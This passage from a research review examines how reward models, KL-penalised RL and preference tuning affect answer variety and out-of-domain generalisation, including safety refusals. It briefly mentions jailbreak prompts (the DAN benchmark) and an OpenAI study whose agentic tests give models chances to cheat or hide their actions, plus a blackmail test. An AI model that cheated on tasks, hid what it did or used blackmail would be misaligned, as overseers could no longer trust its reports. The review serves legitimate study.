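Other fixes change how the reward model is trained. Srivastava and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers to be better or worse in one respect, such as accuracy. They also paired answers with an unrelated question and trained the reward model to treat them as tied, since neither was relevant. With one base model, this improved accuracy on 21 of 23 reWordBench edits. Much of the gain was a general improvement rather than resistance to the edits, since accuracy still fell by 19.8% between RewardBench and the edited version, compared with 21.5% for another method. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) reports that accuracy on the original RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 86.8% for a 9-billion-parameter model.

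Both studies tested their reward models by best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. This can improve the answer a user sees, but it leaves the language model unchanged. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model on the selected answers. Across their tests, a model judge chose the results from the repaired reward model up to 59% of the time. When they compared only answers of nearly equal length, the judge chose the fine-tuned model's answers 52% of the time, close to even.

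Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence in *R-Align* that reward models affect training. They took two reward models that write out their reasons and whose accuracies differed by less than a point on each of three benchmarks, and used each to train a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter language model. The rewards rose in both runs, but one language model improved on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction-following, while the other's average score fell sharply.

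The reward model behind the collapse more often chose the right answer for a bad reason. For example, a reward model might prefer a sympathetic reply because it used bullet points. On one benchmark, 59% of its correct choices had unsound reasons, compared with 40% for the other reward model. The two models also differ in size and origin, so comparing them can't establish the cause. However, Lai and colleagues also trained reward models to give sound reasons, and language models trained with those reward models did better. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the reward models' reasons matched them, so the percentages depend on its judgement.

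*CleanRM* (2026) comes closest to testing unfamiliar prompts. It compares methods of correcting for mistaken preference labels by training reward models on one safety dataset and testing language models on three other benchmarks. One of these, DAN, uses jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Every correction method improved safety. One method raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.595 to 0.661 on DAN and from 0.287 to 0.432 on another benchmark. However, the language models may simply have become safer on all prompts, and the tests covered only safety.

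Even a reward that stays accurate may improve the language model less than expected. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) checked a reward against an answer key throughout reinforcement learning. The average gap between the reward's confidence and its accuracy was 7.4 points, about half that of a comparison judge, and the reward stayed reliable as the language model's answers changed. But this advantage only partly carried over to the language model, because for some groups of answers neither the reward nor the judge gave a useful signal. An accurate reward model can also teach a language model to guess if the preferences it was trained on favour guessing.

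Shang and colleagues show why a reward model that makes fewer errors doesn't always train a language model better. Suppose a language model gives a poor answer (reward 0) 69% of the time, a mediocre one (0.5) 30% of the time and an excellent one (1) 1% of the time. The average reward is 0.16. In the simplest version of their theory, training pushes the model towards an answer in proportion to the answer's probability times its reward minus the average. The push is 0.30 × (0.5 − 0.16) = 0.102 for the mediocre answer and 0.01 × (1 − 0.16) = 0.0084 for the excellent one, about 12 times weaker. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre answer 0 would remove the push towards it and could speed up progress towards the excellent one.

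Shang and colleagues therefore designed accuracy measures that give more weight to harmful errors. These usually predicted a language model's performance after RLHF better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

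## Why optimising a reward narrows a model's answers

Even if the reward model scored every answer accurately, the standard training objective would usually still favour a model that gives fewer kinds of answer. The reason can be shown with a short piece of mathematics.

### The objective and its solution

For a given prompt, let R(y) be the reward for an answer y, π(y) the probability that the model in training gives that answer, and π_ref(y) its probability under the reference model. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks for the π that maximises

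(average reward under π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over answers drawn from π, and it is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. Here β is the penalty's weight, so a larger β means a stronger penalty. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) writes this weight as τ, and some other papers use β for its inverse.

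The best possible model under this objective is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why nothing beats π*, rewrite the objective as β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum comes from setting π equal to π*. The formula for DPO's implicit reward is the same equation solved for R, without a constant that all answers to a prompt share.

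*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets fine-tuning with a KL penalty as Bayesian updating. The reference model supplies the prior probability of each answer, and the reward acts as evidence that updates it. Without the penalty, no prior constrains the model, so it can earn the maximum reward by giving a single top-scoring answer every time.

Suppose a prompt has two reasonable readings. The reference model answers the first 60% of the time and the second 40%, and the rewards are 1.0 and 0.9. Keeping this split earns an average reward of 0.96 with no penalty. Always answering the first reading earns 1.0, but with β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.051, which leaves 0.949. The best compromise is to answer the first reading about 80% of the time, for a reward of 0.980 less a penalty of 0.009. A weaker penalty pushes the split further:

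| β | First reading relative to second | Probability of first reading |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1.5 times as likely | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1.7 times | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 4.1 times | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 11 times | 0.92 |
| 0.02 | 223 times | 0.996 |

Answers based on the second reading earned nearly as much reward as those based on the first. Yet at β = 0.02, a user who meant the second reading would get the answer they wanted less than once in 200 attempts.

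### Unequal and equal rewards

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, examine what this solution does to variety. For any two answers, Z cancels out and leaves

log(π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β

The last term turns small differences in reward into enormous differences in probability. With β = 0.001, a value the team describes as common, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one of two initially equal answers more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. Learned reward models rarely give two answers the same score, and some of the differences are errors. Under a weak penalty, such an error could eliminate a good reading.

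Verifiers avoid this problem because they give every correct answer the same reward. The last term is then zero, and the two answers keep the ratio they had in the reference model. Say the reference model gives one correct solution 30% of the time, a different correct solution 2% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. With β = 0.1, the ideal model gives the two solutions about 94% and 6% of the time, and almost no wrong answers. The ratio between the solutions is still 15 to 1, and weakening the penalty doesn't change it.

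If a reference model seldom asks clarifying questions such as "Which Georgia do you mean?", and the reward for asking is no higher than for a confident guess, the ideal model will still ask much less often than it guesses. To become as likely as an answer that the reference model gives 15 times as often, the question would need a reward 0.27 higher at β = 0.1. The required difference is β times the logarithm of that ratio, so it shrinks as the penalty weakens.

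When the penalty is weak, the model can therefore favour a rare answer if that answer has a higher reward. GX-Chen and colleagues showed this in a simulation where a common answer had a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one had a reward of 1.0. They calculated that the preference should switch to the rarer answer at a β of about 0.13, and it switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

Some researchers have tried to preserve variety by swapping the two models in the KL term, because the swapped version is thought to cover all the good options. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the swap changes the ideal solution, but equally rewarded answers keep the same relative probabilities they had before fine-tuning.

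The paper's title overstates its mathematical result. Two equally rewarded readings that start at 60% and 40% keep that ratio, which is not a collapse. In the abstract of the 2026 conference version, GX-Chen and colleagues write more cautiously that common settings "tend to" concentrate probability on a single high-reward region.

### Why training can overshoot

The formula describes the result of complete, perfect optimisation, and real training runs can narrow a model's answers more than it predicts. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to output either 1 or 2 in a set format, with a reward of 1 for either number and 0 for anything else. Most runs learned the task. But across a range of penalty weights, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one of the two numbers, usually 1, which the original model already favoured. The formula predicts that the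 two numbers should keep their original relative frequencies.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) offer an explanation in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. In their simplified setting, as in Shang and colleagues' theory, the push towards an answer is its probability times the amount by which its reward beats the average. Among equally good answers, the more common one therefore gets a bigger push, which makes it more common still and its next push even bigger.

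Suppose a model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another 20%, and wrong answers 50%. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the average reward is 0.5. The push towards each correct answer is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds that average, which gives 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15 and 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10. If training follows this rule until 99% of answers are correct, the model gives the first answer about 82% of the time and the second about 17%, even though their rewards were always equal. The gap continues to grow after that, but more and more slowly.

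A KL penalty pulls the ratio back towards the reference model's, but the pull is weak when β, the penalty's weight, is small. Most of the weights in the experiment with 1 and 2 were 0.03 or less, so the two results are compatible. However, the simplified setting assumes that the model can adjust each answer's probability independently. In a real network, changing the probability of one answer also affects others, so the calculation indicates the direction of the change but doesn't reliably predict its size.

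Both teams propose ways to prevent the narrowing. Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by how often that outcome appears in the current batch. In a simple grid world with four equally good regions, ordinary training settled on one region, while the corrected version reached all four. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the rewards of good answers that the reference model rarely gives, by just enough to offset their rarity. Many of their runs then produced 1 and 2 about equally often and still got the format right. Reward-based training therefore doesn't have to narrow a model's answers this much, though it tends to do so under the usual objective.

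### "Mode collapse" and a mistaken diagnosis

Researchers often call this narrowing "mode collapse". They borrowed the term from work on generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator that can get stuck producing a few types of picture. In November 2022, a researcher writing as janus popularised the term for language models in *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

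The post compared davinci, the original GPT-3, with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions. When janus asked whether bugs are real, the fine-tuned model repeatedly replied, in nearly the same words, that there was no one answer. When janus asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, the fine-tuned model strongly favoured 97, while davinci spread its choices fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. Making the sampling more random didn't restore the variety. The replies hardly changed at a moderate setting and became nonsense at a high one.

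The post's original title attributed mode collapse to RLHF, but janus later added a correction at the top saying that, according to several credible sources, OpenAI did not train text-davinci-002 with RLHF. According to a comment under *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, OpenAI eventually disclosed that it had used supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on model outputs rated 7 out of 7. The most famous example of mode collapse attributed to RLHF therefore came from a model trained only to imitate. RLHF may still have contributed indirectly, because the rated outputs came from a mixture of earlier fine-tuned models. If RLHF had narrowed the answers of any of those models, text-davinci-002 could have learned the same narrowness by imitating them.

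Researchers at the company Conjecture then repeated some of the tests on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and reported the results in *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse* (2023). The preference for 97 disappeared, and across four random-number prompts the base model's choices were not consistently more spread out than those of the fine-tuned models.

Critics objected to the Conjecture team's measure, which was how evenly a model spreads probability over the next token. A model can vary its words and still keep returning to the same idea. The original post includes an anecdote from Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI. A team there accidentally trained a model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment, and its text ended up describing a wedding party whatever the prompt. Two such stories might share few sentences, so a word-by-word measure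 could miss the resemblance.

### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

The dispute over GPT-3 was hard to settle because OpenAI had published little about its training. Olmo 3 is a better subject, and Karouzos and colleagues used 13 of its checkpoints to follow three lineages that start from the same base model. The first lineage is the Instruct models, the second is the Think models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, and the third is the RL-Zero models, which skip SFT and preference tuning. They tested the checkpoints on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, short stories and questions on which people's values differ.

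The main measure of variety is the average distance between the 16 answers to a prompt, with each answer converted into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Lineage | SFT | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
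| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Another measure, which estimates how many meaningfully different answers there are among the 16, fell from about 3.4 for the base model to 1.8 for the finished ones. Variety of wording stayed level or rose. On the story-writing task, the Think model's score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The models were telling similar stories in different words, much as the critics of the Conjecture test had suspected.

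In the Think lineage, nearly all the narrowing came from SFT, which uses no reward. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the training examples. Two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the reasoning examples, and a model that imitates two similar teachers learns a narrow range of answers. But DeepSeek trained R1 with reinforcement learning, so some of the narrowing during SFT may have begun with a reward given to a different model. The same possibility applies to text-davinci-002.

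The 38% loss in the Instruct row also needs care, because Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after that model's own SFT, when it had already lost 62% of the variety in its answers. Further SFT on examples from more sources restored some of that variety. Preference tuning then removed far more from the Instruct model than from the Think model, which had little left. When a model's answers are already alike, the preferred and rejected answers in a pair are also alike, so training on the pair changes the model little.

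Reinforcement learning affected variety less than the theory might suggest. This stage used no KL penalty (β = 0), so the objective had no term to preserve variety, yet the change was small in every row.

Part of the explanation is that the 15-task average hides larger changes. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, reinforcement learning reduced the Instruct lineage's variety by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's. The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's variety partly because, on tasks like GSM8K, they still behaved much like the base model. They got 50–61% of GSM8K problems right on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. The result doesn't show that reinforcement learning could have brought them to Think's accuracy without a similar loss of variety.

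The lineages also differ in several ways, including their data, teachers and starting points, so the study can't isolate the cause of each loss. All the models have 7 billion parameters and come from one family. In earlier experiments on other models, Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF itself reduced variety, so the small effect of Olmo's reinforcement learning may not be typical.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether writing out their reasoning made the Think models' answers alike. They inserted an empty reasoning section to make the models answer at once, and concluded that variety did not return. Their scores support this for mathematics and code, but not for summaries. For Reddit posts, the finished Think model's variety rose from 0.161 to 0.323 without reasoning, close to the base model's 0.353, and it also roughly doubled on one set of news articles. But the quality of the news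 summaries dropped sharply, so the recovered variety may consist largely of bad summaries.

### Fewer errors or fewer good answers?

Some of the lost variety was wrong answers. To distinguish the loss of wrong answers from the loss of good alternatives, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety on six tasks with checkable answers, both across all 16 answers and across only the correct ones.

Suppose variety across all answers falls from 0.30 to 0.10 after fine-tuning, a drop of 0.20, while variety across correct answers falls from 0.20 to 0.08, a drop of 0.12. Then 60% of the overall drop is also present among correct answers and counts as narrowing proper. The other 40% comes from removing errors. The actual shares varied widely:

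| Task | Share of the drop that persists among correct answers |
|---|---|
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three benchmarks) | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | under 10% |

The low figures for code depend partly on the measure. Two programs that do the same job score as similar on a measure of general meaning, even when they work differently. When the team compared the structure of correct programs instead, the Think model's solutions were noticeably more alike than the base model's.

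Losing correct alternatives reduces the benefit of drawing many answers and choosing among them. One common technique takes the most frequent of 16 answers. On GSM8K, this raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4, because Think's 16 answers were nearly identical. A single answer from Think was still right more often than the base model's most frequent answer. On HumanEval, Think solved more problems than Instruct with one attempt (87.7% against 81.2%) but fewer with 16 (95.7% against 98.2%).

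Voting, or taking the most frequent answer, can also lower accuracy. It did so for every model on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Karouzos and colleagues interpret this as narrowing that amplifies an error. But the base model lost accuracy too, so the misconception was probably its most common answer even without fine-tuning.

### From fewer kinds of answer to failures on new prompts

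None of this shows that a narrowed model handles unfamiliar prompts badly. The formula for π* applies to one prompt at a time and uses the rewards for answers to that prompt. How the model answers a prompt that wasn't in training depends on how the network generalises, which the formula doesn't describe.

Robustness depends on a model's ability to respond differently to different prompts, which is separate from how much its answers to the same prompt vary. A model that always responds to "What's the capital" by asking which country the user means gives good answers with no variety. A base model that asks one time in twenty and otherwise guesses is more varied but much less useful. Similarly, a model that is 80% sure of something should say "probably" every time, rather than "yes" four times out of five and "no" the other time.

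Narrowing might make a model harder to steer towards a reading or perspective that the user has asked for. It might also carry over to prompts unlike those in fine-tuning, and janus thought the 2022 post contained an example. Given the opening of a comic story about a lawyer hired by a chatbot, text-davinci-002 repeatedly had the narrator leave almost at once. Such stories were surely rare in its fine-tuning data, so janus took this to mean that the collapse itself had spread to unfamiliar prompts. But when the Conjecture team gave the story to the older davinci model, someone left in six of its first ten completions. The comparison is rough because they used a low-randomness setting, which makes any model more repetitive, but it still removes much of the reason to attribute the behaviour to fine-tuning.

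In one experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues measured the variety and quality of a model's answers to prompts outside the training set. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model with one reward model, then scored its answers to separate creative prompts with another. Two ordinary methods raised the quality score from 1.17 to 1.28 and 1.32, while the number of distinct answers fell from 4.01 to 3.88 and 3.96, a change well within the margin of error. The two versions of the team's variety-preserving method scored 1.45 and 1.60, with 4.14 and 4.62 distinct answers. These results suggest that variety may be worth protecting, but the prompts were ordinary creative requests, with no missing facts or competing readings.

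To connect narrowing with brittleness, an experiment would have to measure how varied each checkpoint's answers are and how well it handles unfamiliar prompts, and show that the checkpoints whose answers narrowed most also declined most on those prompts. It would also have to rule out the simpler explanation that heavier fine-tuning causes both.

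## Performance outside the training domain

A model fine-tuned to summarise Reddit posts may do badly on news articles. Researchers can only tell whether fine-tuning caused this by testing the model on news articles before and after fine-tuning. Several teams have made such comparisons with different rewards and new domains, and their results range from large gains to clear losses.

### RLHF compared with imitation

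Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made the first controlled comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained Meta's base model LLaMA 7B to imitate the summaries attached to about 120,000 Reddit posts. They then trained a reward model on some 64,000 human comparisons of summaries and used it to train the summarisation model further with reinforcement learning. They tested the summarisation model before and after reinforcement learning on new Reddit posts and on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. GPT-4 compared each summary with a reference summary, and each version's score was the share of comparisons its summaries won.

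The RLHF model summarised both Reddit posts and news articles better than the SFT model. Both models did worse on news by a similar amount, so RLHF raised the scores without changing the generalisation gap much. Using the reward model to pick the best of 16 SFT summaries gave better results than RLHF, but it takes far more compute to run.

The reward model seems to have generalized well to news summaries. It matched people's preferences on 75.8% of the Reddit comparisons and 71.6% of the news comparisons. People agree with each other less often about news summaries (about 66% of the time, against 70% for Reddit), so the small drop may be only because the news comparisons were harder to judge.

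The evidence for RLHF's advantage on news comes from GPT-4's judgements, and a small check with human raters didn't confirm it. On a sample of 25 articles, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF summary to the reference 24% of the time and the SFT summary only 8% of the time. Human raters preferred each to the reference 30% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with the raters on more than 70% of individual comparisons, and the sample is too small to overturn the main result. Still, readers might see less of a difference than GPT-4 did.

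Kirk and colleagues also tested general instruction-following models that another team had trained from LLaMA 7B. One new test set, AlpacaEval, has prompts from several public sources. The other, Sequential Instructions, has prompts with several steps, such as summarising the history of the Cold War, explaining its outcome and discussing its significance today. RLHF beat SFT on both. The two methods had similar generalisation gaps on AlpacaEval, but RLHF had a much smaller gap on Sequential Instructions. Kirk and colleagues suggest that RLHF's advantage may grow as prompts become less familiar.

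However, AlpacaEval may be the less familiar test set. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) compared the prompts in each set with the SFT prompts. They found that AlpacaEval's were less similar, while Sequential Instructions differed mainly in difficulty. The result may therefore mean that RLHF made the model better at handling long, demanding requests, not necessarily unfamiliar ones.

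RLHF also reduced variety on the summarisation task. The RLHF model's answers to the same post were more alike in wording and meaning than the SFT model's, and its answers to different posts were slightly more alike too. Kirk and colleagues regard the second result as the first rigorous evidence that RLHF pushes a model towards one style whatever the prompt. They tried to recover the lost variety with a stronger KL penalty, but both quality and variety fell. According to the formula for the ideal model, a stronger penalty should increase variety, so the explanation probably lies in how training proceeds, but the team didn't identify it.

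### From Reddit posts to news articles

Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with SFT but left out the base model, so their results can't show whether fine-tuning as a whole helps on a new domain. Karouzos and colleagues included base models in their study of domain shift, which is separate from their study of variety in Olmo 3's answers. They compared five preference-tuning methods on the same shift from Reddit to news.

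Three of the methods are offline, so they learn from a fixed set of judgements. DPO uses pairs of answers. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) uses single answers labelled "desirable" or "undesirable". ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) trains the model to imitate the preferred answer and makes the rejected one less likely in the same step, without a reference model. The other two methods, PPO and GRPO, are online, so the model generates new answers during training and a reward model scores them. Kirk and colleagues used PPO. GRPO compares each answer's score with the average for its group, much like the last stage of Olmo's training.

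The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, trained only on Reddit data. The scores are the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-5-nano judged the model's summary better than a human-written one. The last column shows how much 16 summaries of the same news article differ in meaning.

| Training | Reddit | News | Gap | Variety on news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 45.0 | 16.0 | 29.0 | – |
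| SFT | 59.6 | 36.1 | 23.5 | 0.46 |
| SFT, then KTO | 81.1 | 51.1 | 30.0 | 0.41 |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 | 31.8 | 0.24 |
| SFT, then ORPO | 61.0 | 35.3 | 25.7 | 0.32 |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 | −15.4 | 0.21 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 | 3.8 | 0.35 |

The base model already had a 29-point gap between Reddit and news, so preference tuning can't account for most of the gap in the later rows. SFT on Reddit summaries more than doubled the news score. KTO then added 15 points on news and 21 on Reddit, which widened the gap by 6 points.

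The DPO and GRPO models are almost equally good at summarising news, at 58.1% and 58.8%, but the gap between Reddit and news scores is more than eight times as large for DPO. Karouzos and colleagues conclude from this that offline methods are highly brittle when the domain changes, but DPO's gap is larger because the DPO model is much better at summarising Reddit posts. PPO's negative gap is also a misleading sign of generalisation, because the model lost 15 points on Reddit during PPO training, which the team attributes partly to forgetting.

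This experiment also measures variety and performance on a new domain in the same models, which provides some of the evidence missing from the case against narrowing. The two models with the least variety, DPO and PPO, were among the three best on news, while the SFT model had the most variety and came second to last among the fine-tuned models. Six models are too few to establish a relationship between variety and performance, but narrower answers didn't prevent good performance on news.

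Skipping SFT hurt performance more. The base model trained directly with DPO scored 85.2% on Reddit but only 38.3% on news, 20 points lower than with SFT first. That is still well above the base model's 16%.

The pattern was different for Olmo 3 7B. Its base model did almost as well on news (39.1%) as on Reddit (41.8%), and training on Reddit alone changed its news score by only a few points with most methods. ORPO, which had not improved Llama's news score, raised Olmo's from 39.0% after SFT to 54.0%. So the choice of base model can matter as much as the choice of method, and a ranking of methods from one model may not hold for another.

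### Engineers and cooks

For a second shift, Karouzos and colleagues trained models on answers from AskEngineers, a Reddit forum, and tested them on questions from AskCulinary, a forum about cooking. They describe performance here as largely unaffected by the change of domain because the gaps were small. The individual scores for Olmo are less reassuring:

| Training on engineering answers | Engineering | Cooking |
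|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 60.7 | 57.3 |
| SFT | 61.3 | 64.4 |
| SFT, then DPO | 60.3 | 57.5 |
| SFT, then KTO | 62.7 | 58.6 |
| SFT, then ORPO | 53.3 | 48.1 |
| SFT, then PPO | 61.0 | 58.2 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 61.5 | 58.3 |

SFT raised the cooking score by 7 points, and every preference-tuning method then lowered it by 5.8 to 16.3 points. Four of the five models scored about the same as the base model, and ORPO scored well below it. Since the engineering scores barely rose, preference tuning did harm here without an obvious benefit. The same methods raised or lowered Llama's cooking score by about 2 points at most.

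Small differences in these scores mean little. Karouzos and colleagues had people judge 60 pairs of answers from each forum, and the judge model agreed with individual raters only 62–80% of the time. The raters didn't agree with each other much more often, so part of the uncertainty comes from the task itself.

The judge also failed to detect style carried over from training. One user asked why recipes put chopped vegetables under a roasting turkey. A Llama model trained on engineering answers explained that the vegetables soak up fat, which could otherwise smoke or start a fire in the oven. The answer is reasonable, but it reads like an engineer's answer rather than a cook's. When the team told the judge to also look for the manner of a professional cook, the model's score on cooking questions fell from 61.5% to 57.6%.

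The preference-tuned model gave a familiar kind of answer where a different one would have been better, much as critics of reward-based fine-tuning expect. But preference tuning probably wasn't the main cause, because the model trained with SFT alone lost nearly as much under the stricter judge (3.0 points, compared with 3.8 for the preference-tuned model).

### Pseudo-labelling

Developers often have plenty of prompts from a new domain but no human preferences for them. Pseudo-labelling uses a larger model to create the missing preference data. Karouzos and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B write three answers to each prompt in the new domain, then treated each one as preferred and the original human-written answer as rejected. They used this data for both SFT and preference tuning.

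SFT on summaries written by a larger model raised Llama 3.1 8B's scores more than any other approach. After SFT on the larger model's news summaries, Llama 3.1 8B won 83.4% of comparisons on news, up from 36.1% with ordinary SFT on Reddit. Adding preference tuning did not help. KTO and ORPO left the win rate on news about the same, and DPO lowered it to 78.5%. SFT on a tenth of the larger model's summaries worked just as well, with a win rate of 83.7%.

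Some of the improvement might have come from having a better teacher, regardless of subject. To check, the team had the larger model summarise Reddit posts instead and trained on those summaries. This raised the news score to only 44.2% after SFT, so most of the benefit came from training on news. After that training, news was no longer a new domain for the model. Pseudo-labelling extends the training domain cheaply, but a high score afterwards is weak evidence of how the model would handle a domain that the developers hadn't thought of.

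However, the summaries became much less varied. On the measure used in the first table, SFT on the artificial data reduced variety from 0.46 to 0.07, and the offline methods stayed at 0.07 or 0.08. PPO and GRPO kept more variety, at 0.22 and 0.25. Summaries of articles about food fads, a Greek island and football technology all began "The article discusses" and went on to what the author described or advised. About 10% of the summaries matched this template, compared with 0.2% of the human-written ones. The larger model, which served as the teacher, used the template in 10.5% of its own summaries, so the smaller model had learned it from the larger one.

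The win rates probably overstate the improvement in quality. In a sample of 200 pairs, the judge preferred the larger model's news summary to the human-written one 96.5% of the time. A student model that copies the larger model will therefore beat such human-written summaries very often, even if readers would find its summaries monotonous. The team didn't have people check the judge's verdicts on summaries.

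### Refusing harmful requests in new domains

Safety training is a useful test of generalisation because developers can't anticipate every harmful request. Karouzos and colleagues trained models on requests about cybercrime and tested them on requests about violence and physical harm. With a reward model trained on cybercrime data, GRPO produced safe answers to 43.9% of cybercrime requests and 39.5% of those about violence. The small gap isn't evidence of good generalisation, since the model had learned little about safety in either domain. Applying KTO directly to Olmo's base model worked much better, raising the share of safe answers about violence from 48.2% to 76.5%.

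Janiak and colleagues compared more methods on safety. They started with a LLaMA 7B model already fine-tuned on general instructions (SFT), and trained it with each preference-tuning method on a mixture of general and safety data. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer to a harmful request. One test set came from the same source as the safety training data, and the other two, BeaverTails and DataAdvisor, came from other sources.

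| Training | Familiar source | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
| SFT, best of 16 answers | 13.3% | 54.0% | 88.1% |
| ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% |
| KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| PPO | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% |
| DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |

All four preference-tuning methods made the model safer on the new sources, and it still refused at most 2.2% of harmless requests. The comparison with SFT isn't quite fair because the SFT model had seen no safety data, so differences among the four methods are more informative. KTO was slightly safer than PPO on the familiar source, so testing only on familiar prompts would not have revealed that KTO answered 37.1% of DataAdvisor's harmful requests while PPO answered almost none.

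The best-of-16 row shows how much changing the language model itself matters. Best-of-16 sampling uses the same reward model as PPO, but it can only choose among answers that the SFT model writes. If all 16 answers to a request are harmful, a good reward model can't help. PPO makes refusals that earn high rewards more common, and the model learned to produce them for requests from other sources too.

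No method generalised best on every measure. DPO did well, although it had the largest gap of the Llama models trained on Reddit. PPO was nearly as good as DPO on safety but did worse on factuality. Janiak and colleagues measured factuality as the share of answers that a judge rated at least as accurate and complete as a reference answer. This share was lower on AlpacaEval than on familiar instructions, by 17 points for PPO, 15 for DPO, 14 for SFT and 12.5 for KTO.

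Limited transfer also occurs with other kinds of training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes an experiment on three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's 2025 reasoning models. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 stories, articles and other texts in which AI systems behave well, a second on the same number in which they behave badly, and a third on neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

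The documents had less effect on tests that were less like them. On multiple-choice questions about scenarios similar to those in the documents, the copy trained on examples of good behaviour did best and the copy trained on examples of bad behaviour did worst, as expected. On chat tests, these two copies usually scored about the same as each other, and at least as well as the third. On agentic tests, where a model carries out tasks and may have a chance to cheat or hide what it has done, the average scores of the three copies didn't differ significantly.

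Reinforcement learning seems to have had a broader effect. As it progressed, scores improved on every chat test except one about blackmail, even though the rewards had nothing to do with safety. OpenAI didn't control for whether the models recognised that they were being tested, so some of the differences in these scores may reflect that recognition.

### Training on mathematics and code

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards may transfer poorly, since programs can check answers in only a few subjects. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu et al., 2025) compared 18 open models trained with reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics and code, with the models their developers had started from. The 16 benchmarks covered mathematics, code and what the paper calls knowledge-intensive reasoning, such as law, finance and medicine. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 points in the domains a model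 had trained on and fell by 3.2 points elsewhere.

Individual models varied widely around these averages. Outside the training domains, 12 models got worse and 6 improved. The median change was a loss of 2.5 points, but three models lost more than 20 points and one gained 24. Eight of the 18 also got worse inside their training domains, which suggests that some of the training runs or tests had problems unrelated to the change of domain.

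Answer format may be one of those problems. Hu and colleagues report that Fino1-8B, a model trained on financial questions, scored 1.3% on the medical benchmark PubMedQA, while its starting model scored 3.3%. The possible answers on PubMedQA are yes, no and maybe, so random guessing would do far better than either model. The scoring program probably failed to recognise most of their answers, as happened with the unboxed answers in Lyu's study. In that case, the drop is very weak evidence about the model's medical knowledge.

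Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment in which they trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, each on 40,000 problems from a different domain: mathematics, code or knowledge-intensive reasoning. The mathematics copy improved at mathematics and code, and the code copy improved at code, but both got worse at knowledge-intensive tasks. As training on mathematics continued, the gap between the model's gains in mathematics and its gains in other domains grew, then levelled off after one pass through the data.

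According to the team, practice at mathematics helps with code, and vice versa, because both require a precise sequence of logical steps. Interpreting a contract or a medical study calls for broader knowledge and judgement.

The third copy's results are harder to explain. Training on knowledge-intensive problems made it better at mathematics, left its coding about the same and made it significantly worse at knowledge-intensive benchmarks. Hu and colleagues argue that the tasks in this category have too little in common for practice on some to improve others. The team had also removed questions that only required recalling a fact, so the training problems may have differed from the benchmarks in other ways. Either way, two sets of questions may need different skills even if both are labelled "knowledge-intensive".

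### When preference tuning helps

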